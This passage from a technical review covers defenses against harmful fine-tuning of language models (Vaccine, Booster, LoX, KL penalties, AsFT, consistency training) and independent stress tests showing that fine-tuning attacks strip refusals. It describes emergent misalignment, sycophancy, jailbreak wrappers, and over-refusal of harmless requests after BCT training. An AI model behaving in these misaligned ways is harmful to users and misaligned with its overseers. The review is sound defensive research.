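| 2,500 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

Booster worked much better than Vaccine, but both became less effective as the attack grew. With 2,500 examples, 250 of them harmful, Vaccine hardly helped. The results also depended on the customer's task. Booster lowered the attack success rate by 25 points with 1,000 examples of sentiment classification, but by only 4 points, from 40.7% to 36.7%, with 700 examples of general instructions. Vaccine raised the rate to 43.4% on the general instructions.

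A bad choice of settings can be worse than no defense. Increasing the simulated step α from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the ASR from 8.3% to 72.4%. With λ = 100 instead of 5, the ASR was 77.2%. Huang and colleagues suspect that such a strong penalty interferes with learning the safe answers. Another possible reason is that the bracket in the formula is also close to zero for a model that already gives harmful answers, because one more step has little left to improve. The simulated attack also needed enough data. The ASR was 5.1% with 50 harmful examples and 54.0% with 20.

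### What a KL penalty would change

Vaccine and Booster are loss-robust methods. Booster does subtract one number from another, but both are losses on fixed harmful answers, and the method never compares the model's output distributions. A version of Vaccine with a consistency penalty would minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x;\varepsilon)\big)\Big]$$

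The safety loss now applies to the undisturbed model. It is still needed because the KL term is also low for a model that consistently complies with harmful requests. The KL term extends SMART's embedding penalty to every layer. It does not require safe answers, so the developer could also apply it to harmless prompts, where the model's behavior should stay the same too.

The search for the worst shift would have to change as well. Vaccine finds it from the gradient at ε = 0, but the KL divergence is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero. The search could start from a small random shift instead, as in virtual adversarial training.

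For Booster, the corresponding penalty would compare the model's replies to harmful requests before and after the simulated step:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Booster measures only the probability of the harmful answers in its dataset, whereas this penalty would measure any change in the reply. The target would be a model that refuses if a frozen reference model replaced $p_\theta$.

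There is little evidence on how well such penalties would work. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen defenses against harmful fine-tuning. As the survey describes them, none penalizes the divergence between the model's outputs with and without a perturbation. One of the fifteen, *Antibody* (2026), comes close by training the model to keep giving a generic refusal after a simulated harmful step, but its loss is still computed on a fixed answer.

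Vaccine's experiments include a baseline with KL regularization. With 10% harmful data, the baseline's attack success rate (ASR) was 54.0%, about the same as with ordinary safety training, and its task accuracy was nine points lower. The lower accuracy suggests that the penalty constrained the customer's fine-tuning rather than the safety training, so this result is weak evidence about the formulas above.

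### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Huang and colleagues had already combined Vaccine and Booster in the Booster experiments, using 500 safety examples instead of the usual 5,000. Averaged over the five sizes of user data, the ASR was 62.1% with Vaccine, 45.1% with Booster and 41.2% with both. Booster alone had averaged 23.3% with 5,000 safety examples, so using ten times as much safety data helped far more than adding Vaccine.

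*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, September 2026) tested a new combination of Vaccine and Booster on Llama-2-7B. Each training step computes the safety gradient under Vaccine's shifts and adds Booster's gradient difference. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 500 harmful examples. The moderation score is OpenAI's automatic rating of how harmful a reply is, from 0 to 1.

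| Safety training | Moderation score after attack | Refusals after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine alone | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster alone | 0.401 | 50% |
| Combination | 0.315 | 20% |
| Combination, second run | 0.329 | 40% |

The combination had the lowest moderation score, and Booster alone refused most often. Akram and colleagues suggest that perturbing activations mainly makes the content of replies safer, while resisting the harmful weight step mainly preserves refusals. They warn that they used ten prompts and a single run per configuration, without a fixed random seed. The difference between refusal rates of 50% and 20% is only three refusals, which could easily be chance. The second run of the combination had twice as many refusals as the first.

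The Booster result is doubtful for another reason. Akram and colleagues set λ to 0.001 instead of the original default of 5, which makes the gradient difference 5,000 times weaker relative to the safety gradient. Their "Booster alone" may therefore have been little more than ordinary safety training. They did not test an undefended model, so there is no way to check.

### Strengthening safety without noise

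Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, make refusals harder to remove without any perturbation or further training. Their method takes the change in weights that safety training produced and exaggerates its main directions:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_{\text{align}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W_{\text{align}})$$

W_base is a weight matrix before safety training, and ΔW_align is the change that safety training made. Proj_k keeps only the part of this change along its k strongest directions. Perin and colleagues used α = 1.25 and k = 6, the fewest directions that reproduced the safety-trained model's refusals. Along these six directions, the weights end up 2.25 times as far from W_base as safety training alone had moved them.

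They applied this to a Llama-2-7B model that they had trained for safety on 65,600 examples, then fine-tuned it in five ways. The ASR comes from 100 AdvBench requests:

| Fine-tuning data | Purpose | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | Benign | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | Benign | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (instructions) | Benign | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | Deliberate | 63% | 9% |
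| 10 examples of a new persona | Deliberate | 84% | 42% |

These differences are large, even for 100 prompts, and LoX hardly affected how well the model learned the new tasks. Math accuracy after fine-tuning was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it. The persona attack still succeeded on 42% of requests. Its training examples contain no harmful answers, so a filter for harmful content might not catch them.

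Perin and colleagues conclude that LoX moves the model from a narrow valley to a flatter region, where changes in the weights affect refusals less. A simpler possibility is that the model starts further from the point where it begins to comply, so the same fine-tuning no longer makes it comply. These explanations are hard to separate because a model that refuses more confidently also looks flatter. More safety data had a similar effect. Without LoX, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K was 33% for a model with 22,500 safety examples and 15% for one with 65,600.

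### Stress tests with deliberate attacks

Developers of a defense usually choose the attacks they test it against. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), most of these tests use harmful data similar to the defense's training data, and no one has systematically tested robustness to other harmful data. Independent groups have found much weaker protection.

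Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested RepNoise and TAR, two defenses related to Vaccine and Booster. RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful requests toward random noise, and TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. For RepNoise, they repeated the original attack five times, changing only the order of the training data. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run was almost as harmful as an attack on the undefended model.

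TAR lowered a model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge to about 25%, the level of guessing. Its developers reported that two of three attacks failed completely. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, and the best run of each raised accuracy above 60%. Changing the training software or the learning-rate schedule made the attacks more reliable. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works partly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, which an attacker can avoid with more careful settings.

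Zloczower and colleagues tested Vaccine, Booster, and four other defenses. They applied each to four chat models, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, with three passes through the data. Scores from StrongREJECT, a judge that rates from 0 to 1 how useful a reply is for a harmful request, were higher after fine-tuning than at release in all 72 runs. The average rise was 0.372, though the smallest was only 0.022. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

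At that learning rate, the harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B-chat defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393. Its accuracy on general tests also rose, from 45% to 54%, so the attack did not reduce the model's general ability. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most defenses delay the damage. This may overstate the defenses' effect, because in most runs harmfulness rose over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

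One defense, VAA, did hold on one model. It combines worst-case weight changes with extra attention to the safety examples that the model handles worst. On Zephyr-7B, another open chat model, VAA kept the score below 0.07 at every learning rate, but it had lowered the model's general accuracy from 66% to 43% before the attack began. On Qwen3-8B, VAA limited the final score to 0.241, but general accuracy fell to about 26%, so the attacker would have gained a nearly useless model.

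These attacks used only harmful data, which is much harsher than the mixtures of harmful and harmless data that Vaccine and Booster were designed for. Each run used a single seed. The attacks are still the right test for published weights, where nothing forces an attacker to mix in harmless examples or stop early.

*TamperBench* covers more kinds of attack. For each pairing of 21 open models with nine attacks, the benchmark tries 40 settings and keeps the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%. Every model, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defenses, reached a StrongREJECT harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in independent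 tests is several hundred.

A single score after a fixed attack can hide this kind of failure, so *TamperTest*, another recent benchmark, measures safety throughout fine-tuning and not just before and after. Researchers still compare new defenses with Vaccine and Booster, as *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* did in November 2026, but beating them at one attack size is little evidence of how a defense will perform under longer attacks.

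### Protection against benign fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues point out that a defense that fails against attackers could still help customers who fine-tune a model without wanting to remove its refusals. They ask developers to state whether a defense addresses deliberate removal or accidental loss.

There is little evidence that Vaccine or Booster protects a model during harmless fine-tuning. In the Booster experiments, fine-tuning on harmless sentiment data left the ASR at 1.3% with ordinary safety training, 1.3% with Vaccine and 1.9% with Booster, so there was little damage for either method to prevent. Training on short sentiment labels is an easy test. General instruction data did much more damage in Fraser and colleagues' experiments and to Perin and colleagues' undefended model, but neither Vaccine nor Booster reports a test on such data without harmful examples mixed in.

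Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model defended with RepNoise on 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful requests. One set of examples gave the model a new persona, and the other consisted of Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked out for this kind of attack, so this was not quite ordinary use. The result still shows that checking the uploaded data for harmful content is not enough.

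LoX has the best results for ordinary fine-tuning, with an ASR below 10% after fine-tuning on each of three harmless datasets, but these results come from one model. A consistency penalty for the same problem could simulate fine-tuning steps on harmless instruction data instead of harmful answers, and penalize changes in the model's replies to harmful requests. The test would then need a different instruction dataset from the one used in the simulated steps, since a customer's data will rarely resemble the developer's.

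## Training experiments that limit drift during fine-tuning

Whoever runs the fine-tuning can protect a model's behavior during training, in addition to any defenses built in beforehand. The trainer can add a KL penalty with the frozen safety-trained model as the reference. The perturbation is then the fine-tuning itself. The customer wants some of the model's behavior to change, so the penalty has to block some changes and allow others. The prompts on which the trainer computes the penalty largely determine which changes it blocks.

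### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write code with hidden security holes. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from the loss of refusals, in which a model complies with harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model may give harmful answers even to harmless requests.

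*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the usual scores for emergent misalignment change substantially when the same answers are graded with a different judge or threshold, and that these scores don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### A KL penalty on the customer's data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared methods that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They trained LoRA matrices on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 5,400 subtly harmful examples from one of four areas: insecure code, or bad legal, medical or security advice. They then asked the model eight general questions many times, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and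 above 50 for coherence.

They computed the KL penalty on the customer's own training examples, with λ = 0.1. This takes little extra memory because switching off the LoRA matrices recovers the reference model. They also tested LDIFS, an older method for reducing forgetting, which penalizes the squared distance between the fine-tuned and reference models' activations at every fifth layer. A third method mixed in 5% of selected safe examples.

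The first number in each table cell is the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions. The second is the percentage of misaligned answers to new questions from the same area as the training data.

| Training data | No defense | KL penalty | LDIFS | Selected safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.6 / 53.0 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
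| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 24.4 / 17.7 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misalignment in all four cases. Incoherent answers also fell, from 22.7% to 2.3% after training on the legal data, so the penalty did not lower the misalignment score by making answers incoherent. It also reduced broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B, from 40.8% to 5.8% after training on legal data and from 35.4% to 2.5% after training on medical data.

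Nearly all these scores come from single training runs. A second table in the paper gives 3.0% instead of 2.2% for the same model, legal data and penalty. The percentages are multiples of 1/2,400, so the difference is about 18 answers, which sampling alone could produce. Such noise could explain a one-point difference between two defenses, but not a tenfold reduction.

LDIFS had almost no effect on broad misalignment and left the narrow behavior unchanged. The results were about the same for every λ from 0.01 to 1. The penalty was apparently too weak to influence training, so the experiment doesn't rule out that matching activations could work.

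### What the KL penalty costs

The KL penalty also suppressed the narrow behavior, cutting bad legal advice from 22.7% to 8.7%. Kaczér and colleagues count this drop as a loss, even though the advice was bad, because they want to know whether a customer can still teach the model something unusual.

Their arithmetic test addresses this more directly. The model must simplify expressions in which the operators have new meanings. If + and × swap meanings, for example, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, along with results for questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

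| Task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal arithmetic | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| + and × swapped | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Two pairs swapped | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.0 |
| Four operators rotated | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 |
| Faroese questions | 0.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |

With the penalty, the model learned none of the new meanings. This is surprising for such a small λ. If the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p)$ and the model can fit each prediction freely, the combined loss is lowest at

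$$p = \frac{q + \lambda\,p_{\theta_0}}{1+\lambda}$$

where q is the distribution in the training data and $p_{\theta_0}$ is the reference model's. For λ = 0.1, a new answer that the reference never gives would still get a probability of 1/1.1, or 91%. Reversing the order of the KL divergence also leaves the new answer favored unless the reference gives it an extremely low probability. A penalty of this nominal strength therefore need not prevent learning. Perhaps it slowed learning so much that training ended too early, or perhaps the code sums the divergence over tokens but averages the task loss, which would make the real weight far larger than 0.1.

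Kaczér and colleagues consider the Faroese task more realistic and leave open how much the penalty would hurt ordinary customers. The Faroese result offers limited reassurance, though, because the answers are extracts from a given text, and the score of exactly 0% before training suggests that the model mainly had to learn the expected format. Learning a format requires a much smaller departure from the reference model than learning new rules of arithmetic.

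In a small reinforcement learning test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on math problems rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a KL penalty and to 87.7% with a KL coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 1, it fell to 61.3%. These scores are averages over three seeds.

A smaller λ sometimes gave a better compromise in the misalignment tests. With λ = 0.03, broad misalignment after training on the code data fell to 0.5%, and the model still wrote insecure code about as often as it did without a defense. After training on the legal data, however, the same λ left broad misalignment at 18.4%, so a provider that doesn't know what a customer will upload can't choose the right value in advance.

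### Adding safe examples instead

The selected safe data gave the best overall results. To choose them, Kaczér and colleagues took ordinary question-and-answer pairs and measured how well an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned models predicted each answer. They scored each pair by

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \epsilon}$$

where L is the average loss per token and ε keeps very small losses from dominating. The highest-scoring pairs are those that a misaligned model predicts much worse than an aligned one. Refusals dominated the top of this ranking and made the fine-tuned model less coherent, so they removed them. The misaligned models came from areas other than the customer's, as they would in a real service.

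On the 32-billion-parameter model, adding 5% more data did not beat the KL penalty in every area. After fine-tuning on medical data, broad misalignment was 7.9% with the added data and 2.5% with the penalty. Adding 50% more data reduced it to 0.4%, but training takes about 50% longer.

Added examples may also work partly through superficial features. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

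Kaczér and colleagues also tried mixing general prompts, with answers written by the original model, into the fine-tuning data. Training on these answers is a sampled form of KL matching, as in Q-resafe, but on general prompts instead of the customer's data. With 5% of such examples, broad misalignment after training on the legal data was 2.5%, about the same as with the KL penalty. Bad legal advice stayed at 23.4%, so the model still learned the narrow task. The KL penalty therefore seems to hinder that learning largely because it is computed on the same examples that the customer wants the model to learn.

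### Learning only the narrow behavior

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

Adding good advice from other fields did not solve the problem. Emergent misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the data was bad. It disappeared only at a ratio of one part bad data to twelve parts good, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

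A KL penalty on text about other topics worked. The researchers rewrote the medical examples as parallel questions in fields such as finance, with both good and bad answers, and penalized divergence from the original chat model on this text. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but no misaligned answers to general questions.

This seems to contradict Kaczér and colleagues, who suppressed most broad misalignment with only 5% added data. The results differ partly because Soligo and colleagues aimed for 0% misalignment, not just a large reduction. Their model was also larger, with 14 billion parameters, and in Kaczér and colleagues' tests the larger model needed more added data. Soligo and colleagues also added advice in other fields, while Kaczér and colleagues added general instructions.

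A low misalignment score can also be misleading. Some models trained with a weaker KL penalty gave no misaligned answers at first, but did so when Soligo and colleagues multiplied the learned weight changes by a larger factor. These models had learned the broad behavior, but too weakly for it to appear in their answers. Scaling up the changes did not produce misalignment in models trained with a strong penalty. This check needs no further training, so anyone testing a KL penalty could easily run it.

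When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data, the models left the narrow solution and became broadly misaligned again. Changing the learning schedule doesn't seem to help. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong runs that had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

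### The misaligned solution is more stable

To find out why training prefers the broad solution, Soligo and colleagues compared how well each solution withstands noise. They did this for three kinds of fine-tuning: LoRA matrices of rank 1 and rank 32, and a steering vector, which is a single learned vector added to the activations. They replaced each learned vector or matrix x with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon\,y$$

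where y is random noise perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, the length stays the same while the direction changes. At ε = 0.6, for example, x′ contains 0.8 times the original and 0.6 times the noise. The researchers then measured how much the loss on the bad medical advice rose.

The loss rose more for the narrow solution at every noise level in all three setups. The broad solution also fitted the training data better with smaller weight changes, which helps explain why ordinary training reaches it first.

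How the noise is scaled may explain some of the difference in stability. The noise is proportional to the learned change, and the narrow solution typically works best with a larger change, so the same ε may add more noise to it in absolute terms. Soligo and colleagues also caution that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether these measures can predict how a model will generalize.

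Still, the result is a reason not to treat stability as a sign of good behavior. Both models had learned to give bad medical advice, and the more stable one was broadly misaligned. Loss-robust training, which rewards low loss under weight noise, would favor that model on this dataset. A consistency penalty that compared two noisy passes would not discourage it either. The KL penalty led to the narrowly misaligned model because its target was a well-behaved model and it covered topics outside medicine.

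### Holding refusal words in place

Several methods constrain less of the model, in the hope of leaving more room for learning. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, take a few words that are common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", and penalize changes in their raw scores:

$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k}\big(\ell^{\,\text{ref}}_{t,k} - \ell_{t,k}\big)^2$$

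Here ℓ is the score of word k at position t, and T is the number of tokens in a training example. This method is called safety token regularization, and it uses only the customer's data.

After fine-tuning on Alpaca with rank-32 LoRA matrices, Llama-2-7B-chat gave harmful replies to 31.7% of harmful requests. With a penalty on "I" alone, it gave none. In another comparison, the penalty lowered the attack success rate from 16.7% to 2.9%, while the loss on new data from the customer's task rose only from 0.79 to 0.80. The penalty made each training step take about a third longer.

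It isn't obvious why this works. The penalty holds the score of "I" in place but not the scores of other tokens. If "I" stays at 10 while "Sure" rises from 8 to 12, the penalty is zero, but the probability of "I" relative to "Sure" drops from 88% to 12%. Bach and Tran found that using randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer. Holding any small set of scores in place at every position may limit how far the whole model can drift. If so, the tokens' link to refusals matters less than the name suggests.

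The method also worked when the training data consisted of 100 harmful examples, reducing the share of harmful replies from 62.3% to 0%. Here the customer's prompts were themselves harmful, so the penalty applied directly to requests the model should refuse. But Bach and Tran generally used a larger λ for high-risk data, and a provider can do that only if it knows which data is risky.

### Constraining the direction of the update

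Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, constrain the weights and use no prompts at all. They subtract the weights of a model before safety training from its weights afterward and call the difference the alignment direction. AsFT then penalizes the part of each weight update that is perpendicular to this direction:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big\|\Delta W_{\perp}\big\|^2$$

The AsFT paper found that the safety basin of Llama-2-7B-chat was about 13 times as wide along the alignment direction as along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. When the model was fine-tuned to classify news, on data with 0% to 20% harmful examples, the average share of harmful replies was 21.5% without a defense and 4.1% with AsFT. Accuracy on the news task was about the same.

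The alignment direction may contribute little to the penalty's effect. Yang and colleagues found that updates from harmful data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.0006 with it, and they take this as evidence that harm lies in the perpendicular directions. But in a space with millions of dimensions, nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to any given one. If the alignment direction is a single vector, the penalty covers more than 99.9999% of the squared length of such an update, so it is almost the same as an ordinary penalty on the size of the update. A comparison with an ordinary penalty of equal strength would show whether the alignment direction matters.

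AsFT needs the model's weights from before safety training, which many developers publish. If those weights are unavailable, another version of AsFT can estimate the dangerous direction from harmful data. Models fine-tuned with this version gave harmful replies about 9% of the time on average over five dataset sizes, compared with 3.2% for the standard version and 14.8% without a defense.

### Combining weights and activations

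Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, measure change on harmful prompts, where refusals matter most. Their method has two parts:

- It restricts updates to certain layers so that ΔW X ≈ 0, where X holds the layer's inputs on harmful prompts that the original model refused. The update then hardly changes what the layer does with those inputs.
- It adds a consistency penalty on the activations for a separate set of harmful prompts. To select what to compare, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates activations into a large set of features of which only a few are active at once.

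They argue that neither part is sufficient alone, because activations can shift even if the weights barely change. But they derive this for one layer in isolation. For a given prompt, the activations entering a layer can change only if the weights of earlier layers have changed, so a tight enough limit on all weights would also limit the activations. The argument does apply to their own method, which restricts only some of the layers. In the experiments, each part worked well alone, and the combination worked best.

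After fine-tuning on three harmless tasks, Llama-2-7B-chat gave harmful replies to an average of 52.5% of malicious prompts without a defense, 18.9% with AsFT and 10.8% with the combined method. Its accuracy on the new tasks was 85.0% without a defense, 78.1% with AsFT and 85.1% with the combined method. When half of the training data was harmful, the rate of harmful replies was still 30.8% with the combined method, down from 82.0%.

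Without a defense, the chat model fine-tuned on harmless news data gave harmful replies 45.3% of the time in this study. This is surprisingly high, since the same model gave them only 2.4% of the time in the AsFT experiments. The test prompts and training settings differed, and harsh settings can do damage that more careful training would avoid. A defense that repairs such damage may help much less in ordinary use.

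### Gentler training and weight averaging

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, show how much the training settings matter. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat on two harmless instruction datasets and measured the attack success rate by searching for refusal phrases:

| Method | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0% | 18.5% |
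| Penalty on distance from the original weights | 14.4% | 18.5% |
| Better learning rate, batch size and similar settings | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| Weight averaging | 2.7% | 3.1% |

Better settings alone removed more than half of the damage. The choice of data also mattered, since fine-tuning on a third harmless dataset, ORCA, left the attack success rate at or near zero. Bach and Tran's undefended models also seem to have been trained with poor settings. With ordinary LoRA training, average accuracy on reasoning tasks fell from 66.8% at rank 16 to 50.8% at rank 32, while training with their penalty kept it near 68%.

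Weight averaging needs no safety data. After each step, the method updates a running average of the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Kim and colleagues say that the average retains what the original model knew about safety, but their formula doesn't support this for the values of η they used. They give η as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. Even at 0.25, the original model's share of the average falls to about one millionth after ten steps. The measured benefit is large, so the code may differ from the formula. For example, it may mix in the original weights at every step, which would pull the model strongly toward the reference model.

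Weight averaging protected Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct much less against jailbreak prompts than against plain harmful requests. It lowered the attack success rate from 63.5% to 3.1% on plain harmful requests, but only from 83.1% to 70.6% on jailbreak prompts.

### Adapting the constraint to the data

Alssum, Itani and colleagues treat the loss of safety as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. On this view, a constant penalty is unnecessary because most of a customer's data doesn't threaten safety. Goel and colleagues (February 2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, therefore vary the penalty during training. Either a judge model rates how harmful each batch of examples is, or a small classifier predicts harmful intent from the model's activations. High-risk updates must stay close to a safe reference model, and the rest proceed as normal. *Shape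 it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* applies the distinction within single responses, using a guard model to track risk through the text so that training can reinforce the safe parts and suppress the unsafe ones.

Both approaches depend on recognizing harmful data. This could be difficult with the datasets that cause emergent misalignment, where the questions are harmless and the answers only subtly wrong. A classifier that screens questions for harmful intent would catch little of this data. A judge that evaluates the answers has a better chance, but it would need enough legal or medical knowledge to detect the errors.

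### Which prompts and whose consent

The methods differ in where they look for drift and in what the trainer has to supply:

| Method | Where it measures change | What it needs besides the original model |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, Kaczér and colleagues | Customer's data | Nothing |
| KL penalty, Soligo and colleagues | Questions on other topics | Parallel questions and answers |
| Safety token regularization | Customer's data | A few refusal words |
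| AsFT | Weights only | Weights from before safety training, or harmful data |
| Combined constraints | Harmful prompts | Harmful prompts and a sparse autoencoder |
| Weight averaging | Weights only | Nothing |
| Adaptive penalty | Risky batches of customer data | A judge or a risk classifier |

Measuring drift on harmful prompts makes sense for protecting refusals, but it may miss emergent misalignment, which shows up in answers to harmless questions. The experiments with safety tokens, AsFT, combined constraints and weight averaging did not test for emergent misalignment. A provider worried about both problems would probably have to measure drift on harmful requests and on a broad range of ordinary questions, while leaving answers on the customer's own topic mostly unconstrained.

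A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers can apply any of these methods without asking the customer. This includes the combined constraints, which require access to weights and activations. Peng, Zhang and colleagues describe them as suitable only for open models for that reason, but the owner of a closed model has the same access. Customers with unusual tasks would be the ones whose models failed to learn, and they might not know why.

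If the weights are published, an attacker will leave the penalty out. A well-meaning user may also leave it out, or use it once and then continue training without it. When Soligo and colleagues continued training their narrowly trained models without the penalty, the models became broadly misaligned again.

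## Training experiments on consistency across prompts

Consistency training across prompts perturbs the text a model receives rather than the model itself, so its results bear on internal perturbation only by analogy. They matter because researchers have applied this kind of consistency objective directly to safety behavior, in one case in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's commercial model.

### Clean and wrapped prompts

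In both jailbreaks and sycophancy, a model behaves well on a clean prompt but badly on a wrapped one. The wrapped prompt adds something that should make no difference, such as a story around a request for bomb-making instructions or a user's wrong guess at an answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to treat both prompts alike.

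Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, matches outputs. The original model, with weights θ₀, answers the clean prompt, and training makes that answer y more likely after the wrapped prompt. If the answers are random samples, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{wrapped}})\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{wrapped}})\big) + H$$

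where H, the entropy of the original model's answers, does not depend on θ. BCT is thus another sampled form of KL matching with a frozen reference model.

Activation consistency training (ACT) matches activations instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here h is the activation at token position t after layer l, and the second term is a fixed target. The average covers only the shared tokens at the end of both prompts, because matching every position made training unstable.

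Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by running Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on wrapped questions and replacing its activations with those from the clean versions. With this patching, the model avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without it. Patching a single layer gave 65%. ACT is meant to build the same effect into the weights, but the trained model reached only 64%, achieving about 40% of the gain from full patching.

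### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

The three numbers in each cell are percentages for the original model, ACT and BCT. ClearHarm is a set of harmful requests, here wrapped in jailbreaks. The last column covers harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

| Model | Suggested answer avoided | ClearHarm attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 | 95.2 / 93.3 / 92.2 |
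| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0 | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 | 93.3 / 95.2 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 | 98.1 / 100 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 | 97.1 / 100 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 | 98.1 / 95.2 / 73.1 |

The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, but BCT did far better on jailbreaks. Liang and colleagues' case for matching outputs therefore holds for jailbreaks but not for sycophancy. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on both losses at once gave nearly the same results as BCT alone.

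BCT succeeded on Gemini, but it also made the model refuse about 28 of 105 harmless requests, up from two. The training data may explain this, because it paired jailbreak wrappers only with requests that the model should refuse. A model can fit such data by treating the wrapper as a sign of harm instead of ignoring it. Training on wrapped harmless requests, paired with the answers to their clean versions, would penalize that shortcut. Irpan and colleagues left out such data to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding it would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

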